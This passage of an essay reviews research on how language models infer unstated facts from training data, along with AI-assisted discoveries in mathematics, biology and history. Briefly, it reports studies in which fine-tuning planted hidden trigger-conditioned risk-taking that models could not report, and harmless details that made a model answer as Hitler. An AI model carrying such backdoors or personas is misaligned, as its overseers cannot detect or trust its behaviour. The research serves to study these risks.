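The coin task shows that models can combine many weak hints. Even the best statistical method needs at least 122 flips to distinguish, with 90% reliability, a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time. All the fine-tuned models favoured the answer 80%, but those trained on the 80% coin favoured it more strongly. Treutlein and colleagues used that difference to correctly identify which coin a model had trained on for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. The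 models also exaggerated the coin's bias, predicting heads more than 90% of the time for a coin that landed heads 80% of the time.

A model might answer "Paris" only because Paris is a common answer. To check, the researchers measured how often the model gave the same answer when they asked about the other codes. They also put up to 200 of the training statements into the prompt of an ordinary GPT-3.5 model, without letting it write out any reasoning. On the location, coin and parity tasks, it did no better than the baseline. The fine-tuned models therefore probably inferred the hidden fact during training, rather than recalling a few memorised statements and working out the answer when asked.

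GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks used to test both models. On three of these, it predicted the training data no better than GPT-3.5 did, so its advantage there came from using what it had learned to answer new kinds of questions. Treutlein and colleagues caution that size may not be the cause, because the two models may also differ in design and in how OpenAI fine-tunes them.

The set-up made the location task easier than finding an unknown pattern outside an experiment. A standing instruction told the model that the codes stood for real cities, so it only had to work out which ones. The researchers also chose famous cities, because less famous ones didn't work. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 answered Istanbul, even when the training data included distances to nearby Turkish towns. Its earlier training had included far more text about Istanbul, and a few thousand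 distances weren't enough to outweigh it.

Other failures are harder to explain. Models wrote the correct code for $x - 1$ about 65% of the time but showed no sign of being able to for $x + 5$, often answering $x + 2$ or $x + 3$ instead. Yet in a separate run they did well on rules such as $x + 883$. The models were also trained to apply one function to the output of another, using eight of the 19 functions. On the same task with the other functions, they were only 6 percentage points better than the baseline.

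Treutlein and colleagues note that if developers remove a dangerous fact from the training data, a model may still be able to infer it from what remains.

### How little has to change in the network

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, repeated the city and function tasks with Gemma 3 12B, an open model whose internal workings researchers can examine. Each layer of the model passes a list of a few thousand numbers per token to the next layer. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned one layer and compared its output before and after. In nearly every case, the difference lay along the same line, whatever the text. Fine-tuning had mostly taught the model to add a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector.

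They then left every weight unchanged and trained only a steering vector, which they added wherever the code name appeared. The model could then identify the city or describe the function about as well as after ordinary fine-tuning, and sometimes better. In another task, models learned to make consistently cautious choices from examples that never mentioned caution. The steering vector for this task was partly interpretable, since the ten words closest to it included "cautious", "lowering" and the Chinese for "reduce", though also "clarinet".

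Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already has a representation of Tokyo, which other parts of the network use to answer questions about food, language or geography. If so, training on distances only has to connect the code name to this representation, and the model can then use what it already knows about Tokyo. This would explain why the models could answer such varied questions after such narrow training.

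If this explanation is right, the experiments show that models can use indirect evidence to recognise something they already know, but not that they can form a concept their pretraining lacked, which a new scientific idea might require. The explanation is incomplete. The learned vectors barely resembled the obvious candidate, the difference between the network's activity for "Tokyo" and for the code name, and repeated training runs produced quite different vectors. In another task, models trained with either fine-tuning or steering vectors learned almost perfectly to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt, but they couldn't report that they had a trigger.

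### From behaviour back to a name

Abduction is reasoning from an observation to its most likely explanation, as when a doctor sees a rash and infers measles. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, tested whether models can do this with facts from their training. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on descriptions of three fictitious chatbots. Pangolin always replies in German, Albatross answers only yes or no and is always wrong, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The training data contained no examples of these chatbots talking. They then showed the model a conversation in which its own earlier replies fitted one of the chatbots, and asked for its name.

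GPT-4o called itself Pangolin 49% of the time before seeing any replies and at least 84% of the time after seeing German ones. The odds rose by a factor of about 5.5, but a perfect reasoner would have been almost certain, since Pangolin is the only one of the three chatbots that speaks German. GPT-4o failed to identify the other two, and seeing replies full of vowels made it less likely to call itself Axolotl. GPT-4o mini identified none of the three.

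In a second experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o in seven rounds on replies with a growing share of words that begin with vowels. A version previously trained on the descriptions of the chatbots reached a share of 50% after four rounds, while a version without that training took all seven. This is a small, direct example of earlier knowledge reducing the data a new skill requires. Early in the seven rounds, the model also became more likely to call itself Axolotl, but by the sixth round it did so less often than at the start.

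Imran and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may first infer "this chatbot speaks German" and then recall which chatbot does. Or training may have associated the name with German, so that German text makes the model more likely to produce the name. Only the first process would let a model say which chatbot could not have written the replies. They suggest asking models this question but didn't test it.

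In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 personal details that fit Adolf Hitler, such as a love of Wagner. Although each detail was harmless and none named him, the model began to answer as Hitler.

Models also draw unjustified conclusions. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalization or Hallucination?* that correct inferences from new facts and hallucinated ones both come from associating concepts that appear together. Suppose several people in the training data live in Paris, speak French and play chess. Told that someone else lives in Paris, a model may reasonably conclude that she speaks French, but it may also conclude, with no good reason, that she plays chess. Inferences recovered this way still need to be checked against real-world evidence.

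### Boards, maps and dates inside networks

Researchers can also look inside a network for structure it has recovered, instead of asking it questions. *Emergent World Representations* (2022), by Li, Hopkins and colleagues, used the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs, and each move must trap some of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. A player therefore has to know the state of the board to know which moves are legal.

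Li and colleagues trained a small language model on about 20 million randomly generated Othello games, written as lists of moves. The model never saw a board or the rules, but it proposed an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. They then chose one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it, and retrained the model. Its error rate on the missing games was only 0.02%, which shows that it hadn't just memorised games.

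Researchers tested whether the model kept track of the board by using a probe, a small separate network that learns to read a fact from the model's internal activity. The probe misread 1.7% of squares, compared with 26% for a model whose weights were still random.

The usual objection to probes is that they can find information the model doesn't use. The list of moves determines the board, so a powerful probe could compute the board from information about the moves in the model's activations, even if the model doesn't. The comparison with random weights makes this less likely but doesn't show that the model uses the board to choose a move.

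Li and colleagues therefore changed the model's internal activity until the probe read one square differently, for instance as black instead of white. If the model used this representation, its list of legal moves should change to fit the altered board. The intervention reduced the average number of errors in the model's predictions, judged by the altered board, from 2.68 to 0.12. It worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, which the model can't have memorised. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg later found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) that a much simpler probe works if it classifies discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. They could then change a square in the model's representation by adding a fixed direction to the activity.

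In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for geographic and historical information inside Llama 2 models. A simple probe could predict a place's latitude and longitude from the network's activity as it read the place's name. For the largest model, the probe explained about 91% of the variation in position among places around the world that it hadn't been trained on. Similar probes predicted when historical figures died and when works of art appeared.

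This is weaker evidence than the Othello result. Encyclopedias state the coordinates of many cities and the dates of most famous people, so the model may have organised stated facts instead of inferring unstated ones. The probe also did worse when its training data left out every place in a country, so part of its success came from learning where each country was. But Wang and colleagues changed a model's answers about a city by adding a vector, which shows that models use some of what they represent about places.

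A useful internal model can also be badly wrong. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), by Vafa, Chen and colleagues, describes a model trained on the turn-by-turn routes of New York taxis. It nearly always gave valid directions, but the street map implied by its answers contained many physically impossible streets. When the researchers forced it to take detours, its directions often failed.

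### Structure that a model represents but does not use

Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, call a representation inert if a probe can read it but it plays no part in the model's answer. They tested this with structure that models pick up from a prompt, not from training. They assigned common words at random to the squares of a small grid, then wrote out a long walk in which each word was next to the previous one on the grid. They did not mention the grid in the prompt. As four open models with 4 to 27 billion weights processed the walk, their internal activity came to mirror the grid's layout, with neighbouring words closer together.

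The researchers then gave the models a simple puzzle, in which a few examples each paired a word with the one two squares below it and the model had to continue the pattern. On a 4-by-4 grid, the models got at best about 40% right. Some exceeded 75% when the prompt stated the coordinates of every word, so these models could usually work out the rule but usually failed to apply it to a grid they had inferred themselves. The models' internal map of the grid also became less accurate in the part of the prompt that contained the examples.

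Models reliably continued the walk when they had to give the next word immediately. Performance fell sharply even on this task when the walk was in the user's message and the model had to start a new reply, although its internal map was at least as good as in the first case.

Models that write out their reasoning did somewhat better. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 solved some puzzles in which the words formed a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. When the prompt described the grid, both Gemini models were almost perfect. When they had to describe it themselves after reading the walk, they usually recognised its shape, though Lepori and colleagues accepted any answer that mentioned a grid of the right size. Stronger models have appeared since, so these scores may be out of date.

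The study means that a successful probe alone doesn't show that a model has recovered a fact in a form it can use. It doesn't show that structure learned in training also goes unused, and the Othello interventions show that a model does use some of it.

### Facts that work in only one direction

Models can also miss consequences that seem trivial. In 2023, Berglund, Tong and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented facts of the form "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". The models could then answer what Hawthorne had composed, but when asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, they were no more likely to name him than anyone else. Their paper, *The Reversal Curse*, also tested GPT-4 on real celebrities. It named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it correctly named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's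 mother, but failed to name him when asked who her son is. Two other research groups independently found the same effect, and Evans calls it a fundamental limitation of models that predict text from left to right.

The training method explains much of this. Training a model on a statement that Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies* makes the title more likely after the name, but it doesn't train the model to produce the name after the title. If both appear in the prompt, even an ordinary model can give either one when asked about the other.

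The reversal curse doesn't apply to everything a model infers. In *Connecting the Dots*, models that had only seen a function's input followed by its output could also infer the input from the output. The paper suggests this was possible because the functions were simple and the models already knew how to invert such functions, whereas no rule connects a composer's name to a title.

*Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* tested similar inferences with abstract relations. The models saw statements such as $a < b$ and $b < c$ only in training, and then had to judge statements such as $a < c$. They mostly did better than chance, including on tests of symmetry (if $a = b$, then $b = a$), but were far from consistent. The training changed only the vectors that represent the new symbols. That may have helped with symmetry, since changing a symbol's vector affects every statement that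 contains the symbol, whichever side it is on.

The simplest remedy for a developer is to state each fact in both directions, which a model can do when it rewrites training documents.

### Joining two facts, with and without written reasoning

Evans gives the example of asking a model who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. Swift was born in 1989, and Camilo José Cela won that year. Evans uses this example because hardly any document is likely to mention Swift and Cela together. A model that answers immediately has to find the year and then use it to find the winner inside the network.

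Tests can overestimate this ability because a model may answer correctly without combining any facts. For example, a model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born might answer "the United States" because the actress and the country often appear together. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, therefore excluded questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training. On the remaining questions, when the best models got both facts right separately, they combined them about 80% of the time if the facts were linked by a country, but about 5% of the time if they were linked by a year.

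In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts, which rule out shortcuts. Suppose one training document states that Russ is married to Hay and another that Hay was born in Showing. When the models had to say immediately where Russ's spouse was born, they failed. They could succeed if one of the two facts was real and familiar from pretraining, for instance if the first document said that Russ was married to a well-known singer. Possibly a model can connect two facts through a person only if that person has appeared in many different contexts.

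The order of the layers may also matter. A network processes each token through its layers once, from first to last. According to *Hopping Too Late* (2024), by Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, models often identify the link only in later layers, after the layers that could have retrieved the second fact. The researchers tried copying the activity from a later layer back into an earlier one, and in up to 66% of the cases that had failed, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer.

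Written reasoning solves this problem without any change to the network. Once the model has written "Taylor Swift was born in 1989", it can read the year from the text and start again from its first layer to find the prize-winner. The models that couldn't join two invented facts when answering immediately gave accurate answers to the same questions when they could write out the steps, so they had learned both facts and had failed only to join them.

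Recent models are better at combining facts without writing out intermediate steps. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt reports that Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered about 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions this way, compared with about 10% and 4% for GPT-4. The models could have seen all the facts tested many times in pretraining, so the test doesn't show that they can combine two facts that each appeared in only a narrow set of documents.

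Written reasoning helps less with the reversal curse. A model that can't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son has no useful intermediate step to write down, except to list famous actors and recall each one's mother until it finds a match, which works only if the list is short enough. Written reasoning also doesn't always help a model use structure it has inferred. When Lepori and colleagues removed it, Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse, but the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes did much better.

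In all the two-step tests, the question also specifies where to start and what to look for. A person searching a large collection for unnoticed consequences has no such guide. A million facts form about 500 billion pairs, and most pairs imply nothing of interest. A model that could join any two facts perfectly would still need a way to choose which ones to join.

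## Discoveries made from records that already existed

### Fish oil and cold fingers

Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, decided which facts were worth combining by looking for groups of researchers who studied related things but didn't read each other's work.

In 1986 Swanson published an example. Some researchers had found that fish oil makes blood less viscous, makes platelets (the cell fragments that form clots) less sticky, and makes blood vessels constrict less. Others had found that people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers turn white and numb in the cold, often have viscous blood, sticky platelets and vessels that constrict too easily. Together, these findings suggest that fish oil might help. But the two groups of papers rarely cited each other, and Swanson couldn't find anyone who had proposed the treatment. He called this kind of unnoticed conclusion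 "undiscovered public knowledge".

The general pattern is that A affects B and B affects C, so A may affect C. Requiring a middle term narrows the search but still leaves many candidates. If fish oil affects 50 things in the body and each of them is involved in 40 diseases, there are up to 2,000 links to consider. Many will be wrong, because causes don't combine as reliably as facts about where someone's office is. Fish oil might thin the blood too little to matter, or the viscous blood might be a result of the disease rather than a cause.

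DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah (1989), in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon*, reported a trial in which 32 patients took capsules of fish oil or olive oil without knowing which. The researchers exposed the patients' fingers to water as cold as 10 °C and timed how long blood flow took to stop. After six weeks of fish oil, the median time had risen from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes. The benefit appeared only in primary Raynaud's, the form that no other disease causes. Five of the 11 patients with this form who took fish oil no longer had an attack when retested, compared with one of the nine who took olive oil.

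These numbers are so small that, even if fish oil had no effect, the six improvements would be split at least this heavily in its favour about 12% of the time. DiGiacomo and colleagues also gave their own physiological reason for the trial, so they may not have got the idea from Swanson.

In a 1989 note, Swanson wrote that the trial supported his claim that literatures that don't interact are a potential source of new knowledge. I think the trial supports the link between fish oil and Raynaud's much better than it supports his method, because one success doesn't show how often such links turn out to be real. In 1988 Swanson used the same method to suggest that magnesium might prevent migraines, and later trials had mixed results.

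### Ranking materials by the words around them

Swanson chose which papers to connect by reading them. Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues (2019) automated the search in *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*. They trained word vectors, like those used to translate without a dictionary, on 3.3 million scientific abstracts. Then they ranked chemical compounds by how closely the direction of their vectors matched that of "thermoelectric", which describes a material that can turn a temperature difference into electricity.

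A compound could rank highly even if no abstract mentioned it together with the word "thermoelectric". For example, CsAgGa₂Se₄ tends to appear near terms such as "chalcogenide" (a class of compounds) and "band gap" (an electronic property). Many good thermoelectric materials are chalcogenides, and a band gap is important for the thermoelectric effect. The program was given no chemical knowledge, but the wording of the abstracts reflected enough chemistry to produce a useful ranking.

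The program ranked 7,663 compounds that the abstracts had never linked to thermoelectrics. The researchers checked its top ten with quantum-mechanical calculations of the power factor, a measure of how much electrical power a material can deliver. The top ten's average power factor was 3.6 times that of all the candidates and 2.4 times that of known thermoelectrics. This is encouraging, but a good thermoelectric must also conduct heat poorly, which the power factor doesn't measure.

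The researchers repeated the ranking for various past years, each time using only abstracts published before that year. On average, a compound in the top 50 was eight times as likely as a randomly chosen unstudied compound to appear in thermoelectrics research within the next five years. CuGaTe₂, which turned out to be one of the better thermoelectrics, would have been among the top five candidates several years before anyone published on it.

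This backtest counts a prediction as correct if someone studied the material, even if it performed badly. The program may therefore have partly predicted what scientists would find interesting. *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence* (Sourati and Evans, 2023) provides evidence for this. Adding information about which researchers worked on which topics improved predictions of future discoveries by up to 400%. A paper about a material is more likely if someone already works on both the material and its possible use. This makes the backtest weaker evidence about materials, though the calculated power factors don't depend on anyone's interests.

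### Signals that nobody had noticed

In 2018, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues at Google trained a network on photographs of the back of the eye from 284,335 patients. Given one photograph of a man's eye and one of a woman's, it could tell which was which about 97% of the time. Eye doctors couldn't do this and had no reason to think it was possible. The network also estimated patients' ages to within 3.3 years on average.

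The network needed training photographs labeled with each patient's sex. But nobody told it which features to look at, so the researchers couldn't immediately say which ones it used. Such a network may also rely partly on details of how a particular clinic takes photographs. When Korot and colleagues (2021) trained a similar model, its accuracy fell from about 87% to 79% on photographs from a different source.

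Delavari and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, tried to teach people to do what the network did. They looked at which parts of the image affected its answers and wrote down 14 possible differences between men's and women's eyes. Nine showed up in a separate set of photographs, and five of those also held in a third set. For example, men's eyes had longer blood vessels with more branches. Twenty-six eye doctors, who had been guessing at chance level, did much better after learning the new features. Without the extra sets of photographs, the researchers would have reported up to nine differences that didn't hold up.

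Protein sequences contain another signal that nobody put there deliberately. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, so two amino acids far apart on the chain may end up touching. If a mutation makes one larger, the protein may keep working only if the other becomes smaller. Over millions of years, the two positions therefore tend to change together.

Suppose that in a family of related proteins, position 20 has a positive charge in half the members and a negative charge in the other half, and so does position 85. If the charges are independent, knowing one gives no information about the other. If they are always opposite, it gives 1 bit, and the two positions may well touch. But position 85 might touch both 20 and 140, which would make 20 and 140 vary together without touching. Marks, Colwell and colleagues (2011) used a statistical method that separates direct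 from indirect relationships, and calculated the approximate shapes of 15 proteins from sequences that other researchers had already collected.

Language models trained on protein sequences pick up the same signal. Rao, Meier and colleagues (2020) studied models that had only learned to fill in hidden amino acids. They fitted a simple classifier to as few as 20 proteins of known shape, and could then use the models to predict which positions touched in other proteins. AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind released in 2021, predicts shapes much more accurately, and its developers have since published over 200 million predictions. However, it also learned from well over 100,000 laboratory-measured shapes, so it doesn't show what sequences alone can reveal.

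It's less clear whether these models have learned how proteins fold. Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024) found evidence that protein language models mostly store which short stretches of sequence vary together. If so, the models have recovered a regularity in the records but not the physics behind it, and they should do worse on proteins with few known relatives.

### Finding a statement or inferring one

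In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that GPT-5 had found the solutions in published papers. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős problems, had missed these papers. He explained that "open" on his site only means that he doesn't know of a solution.

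This was useful, since even an expert who kept a list of the problems hadn't found those papers. But other mathematicians had already done the reasoning, so the model saved people a search. A model gets more out of the same data when it infers something unstated, and only that kind of success suggests that a learner could manage with less text.

Many cases fall in between, because a proof can contain a real new step even when someone else did much of the difficult work. OpenAI said that, for the problems addressed in its Astra model's August 2026 results, there had been no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Scientific American reported that, according to experts, two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

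To judge a claimed discovery, we need to know whether the answer was already stated in something the model could have had access to, including publications and private documents that people showed it. Failing to find earlier work doesn't prove that none exists, as Bloom's experience shows.

We also need to know how many wrong candidates the search produced. Suppose a program considers a million possible links between foods and diseases, of which 100 are real. It detects 80% of the real ones and wrongly reports one in every 1,000 of the others. It therefore reports 80 correct links and about 1,000 false ones, so only about 7% of its reports are right. Anyone who tested them all and published only the best few could make the program look much more accurate than it is. How much the false ones matter depends on how hard they are to reject. A thousand wrong proofs may matter little if a computer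 can check them, but nobody can afford a thousand clinical trials of useless treatments.

Finally, a good check compares the candidate discovery with evidence that played no part in producing it, such as the extra sets of eye photographs. It is also better if the checker doesn't benefit from a positive answer.

### The maker of an anonymous sketchbook

Yale's Beinecke Library has a sketchbook from 1808 that records a journey from Montreal to Fort William, a fur-trading post on Lake Superior, and back. Nobody knew who had drawn it. In November 2026, Mark Humphries, a historian at Wilfrid Laurier University, announced that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had named the artist after 22 minutes of searching. Its answer was Louis-Guy-Charles-Guillaume de Rohan-Chabot, a French aristocrat who spent most of 1808 in Canada as a British army officer.

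TechRadar's *ChatGPT-6.2 makes 'significant historical discovery' in only 22 minutes* reports that a couple of suggestions in Humphries's prompt turned out to be false leads. The route was common, so the places in the drawings didn't identify the traveller. According to Punto Informatico, the model found a note in a 2014 doctoral thesis about refugees from the French Revolution. The note mentioned Chabot's diaries, held in two archives and ignored by historians.

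The model suggested that a microfilm of the diary at Cleveland State University could settle the question. Humphries checked it and found that the handwriting matched the handwriting in the sketchbook. He also found a page where Chabot described in detail how he had drawn one of the pictures.

This is a strong check if, as it appears, the model hadn't read the diary itself, because it then made a prediction that could easily have been wrong and the diary confirmed it. Humphries both asked the question and checked the answer, but other historians can compare the same pages. Chabot came close to stating the answer in his diary, where he wrote that he had made sketches on the trip. But nobody had stated that these were the sketches in the Beinecke Library, and working that out required connecting an obscure thesis with a sketchbook in a different collection.

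The success rate is harder to judge. Humphries, who had early access to the model, also tried it on other open questions about the Canadian fur trade, and it often gave only cautious hypotheses. We would need to know how many of its confident answers were wrong before trusting one that we couldn't check against a diary. Checking and writing up the discovery also took much longer than the search. Humphries spent about three full days writing it up the way he wanted.

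### The disputed enzyme system

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude had discovered a new system of enzymes in viruses that infect bacteria. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 AI agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours and found more than 200,000 genes for reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* adds that the agents selected 3,500 of these enzymes, then narrowed these to the 20 most compelling.

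One agent noticed short, repeated pieces of DNA next to an unusual reverse transcriptase gene and a gene for an unknown protein. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, a defence system in bacteria that scientists have turned into a tool for editing genes. Anthropic called the new system ART. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* explains that Anthropic acknowledged earlier research had identified the reverse transcriptase, and claimed only to have recognised the pattern beside it.

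A few days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. They hadn't published their findings, but they had regularly used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts. Mestre says in The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that his group had identified the RNA molecules and the associated protein, which Anthropic called Claude's key contribution, more than a year earlier. He worries that Anthropic used his material to train later models.

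According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, Mestre's group had analysed results from the same 2022 experiment that Anthropic said its AI had found by itself. Anthropic replied that it didn't train Claude on users' conversations, that its biology team had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. NDTV reports that there is no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work. The timing and similarity of the findings make it reasonable for him to ask whether it did, but they would also fit two independent searches of the same data.

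If Claude worked independently, the dispute strengthens the case that existing records contained the pattern, because two groups found it there. It weakens only the claim that nobody had noticed it. If Mestre's drafts influenced the model, Claude retrieved an unpublished statement. Repeating the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre uploaded anything could show which happened, but this would require the exact prompts, which Anthropic didn't include in its report.

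Nobody yet knows what the system does. Anthropic's first experiments suggested that it might be programmable, as CRISPR is, but other scientists hadn't reviewed them. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, told CNN that the results were interesting but didn't demonstrate gene editing. Reading more DNA sequences may suggest what the system is for, but confirming that will require laboratory experiments.

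### Hundreds of mathematical proofs

Mathematics is the purest case of recovering unstated information, because a theorem follows from its premises without new observations. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, divided into 372 groups of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

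The most important result concerns the Riemann zeta function, a formula closely connected to how prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis is that all of the function's non-trivial zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. The new manuscript claims that none has a real part above 7/8. This is much weaker than the full hypothesis, but no one had previously proved any fixed limit below 1. The mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł says in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) that most consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from this kind of result.

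Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology called the proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas", some of which he and Radziwiłł had developed. Mathematicians had expected such a proof to need new concepts. If it is right, the mathematical literature already contained what was needed to prove one of the most sought-after results in number theory, but no one had put it together. Swanson found the same situation in medicine, though a correct proof establishes its conclusion with certainty, which a chain of medical findings can't do.

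The release doesn't show how often the model was wrong. If each group of results answers one problem, the model produced something worth publishing for about 9% of the problems. For the rest, it may have given up, produced a false proof or proved something uninteresting. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks OpenAI should also publish the problems the model failed to solve. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. But Sutherland advises people to treat such claims as unverified until others can replicate the results with the model, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

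It's also unclear who chose the questions. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), several mathematicians suspected that the model had posed some of the problems itself, because those problems were so specific or contradicted what experts believed. OpenAI didn't answer when Scientific American asked about this. Who chose the questions matters because a model that can find good ones needs less guidance about which facts to combine.

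### How much of the mathematics has been checked

OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them, because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). It also revised 14 others. The known error rate is low, but the true rate could be higher because nobody has checked all the remaining manuscripts.

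The most reliable check is to translate a proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that about a third of the results came with formal proofs. Infobae put the share of main results with a Lean proof at about 42% in late November. Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but expects some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. OpenAI had consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about how to release the work, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the group hadn't endorsed the findings.

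Experts have given the zeta function result unusually close attention. OpenAI also released an easier-to-read, human-edited proof of a weaker limit, 11/12. *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann*, by kwnorton, cites a statement by Dunn from 22 October that he believed this second proof was correct. As of 29 October, kwnorton had found no evidence that either proof had completed peer review.

Other proofs may be correct without anyone understanding them. The release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The day after the release, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) reported in *The Mathocalypse* that the proof had passed Lean's check but that apparently no human had understood it yet. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found it full of unclear steps and unexplained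 references to earlier work.

Computers are quickly getting better at this kind of checking. In September 2026, Anthropic's agents took 11 days to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, and by November the company said they could do it in 30 hours. Axiom Math, a start-up, translated the classification of finite simple groups, a proof spread over tens of thousands of pages, and reported 96 minor errors in 47 published papers.

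Lean guarantees that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but people still have to check that it is the statement they care about. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues found that the Lean proof didn't match the accompanying paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen still thinks the code contains a real solution. OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

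A more serious disagreement concerns OpenAI's later claim, on 26 October, to have proved that Yang–Mills theory exists mathematically. Physicists use this theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that a committee of five physicists accepted the proof on 10 November, after checking that about a million lines of Lean code corresponded to the problem. The physicists said they didn't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written version, which remained unpublished.

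The blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* objects that the official description of the prize problem specifically excludes this kind of existence proof unless it also establishes further properties of the theory, and claims that OpenAI's proof does not establish them. If the post is right, this part of the prize problem would still be open even if every line of the code were correct.

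## Models trained only on the past as a test of discovery

Training a model only on text from before anyone knew an answer ensures that the model hasn't read it. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a test for AGI based on this idea. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he suggests training a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it can arrive at something like general relativity, as Albert Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis said that a system that could do this would be AGI.

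General relativity is Einstein's theory of gravity. Newton had treated gravity as a force acting across empty space. In Einstein's theory, matter curves space and time, and a falling object follows the straightest available path through them.

A modern model was trained on many explanations of general relativity, so if it wrote out a convincing derivation from the evidence of 1911, nobody could tell how much came from memory. Deleting every document about relativity wouldn't solve the problem, because later writing about black holes or satellite navigation is full of hints, and the experiments with numbered cities showed that a model can sometimes infer a missing fact from hints. Training only on text from before a cut-off date removes both the theory and the hints. The result is also easier to judge than a new discovery would be, because physicists already know what the right answer looks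 like.

### GPT-1900 and the photoelectric effect

A historical cut-off model is a language model trained only on text written before a chosen date. In 2026 Michael Hla built one called GPT-1900, with 3.3 billion weights, from about 22 billion tokens of pre-1900 text. According to his model card, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, he trained the model further on physics texts, fine-tuned it on physics examples, and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles. Each puzzle describes an observation that nineteenth-century physics couldn't explain, and the model has to work out what is wrong with the old theory.

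One of the puzzles is the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Dim violet light frees electrons from sodium, but red light frees none, however bright it is. Einstein explained this in 1905 by proposing that light delivers its energy in packets. A packet has energy $h\nu$, where $\nu$ is the light's frequency and $h$ is a constant. If an electron needs energy $\phi$ to escape from the metal, the most it can have left over is

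$$E_{\max} = h\nu - \phi .$$

For sodium, $\phi$ is about 2.3 electronvolts. A packet of red light has about 1.8, too little to free an electron. A packet of violet light has about 3.1, so an electron can escape with up to 0.8 left over.

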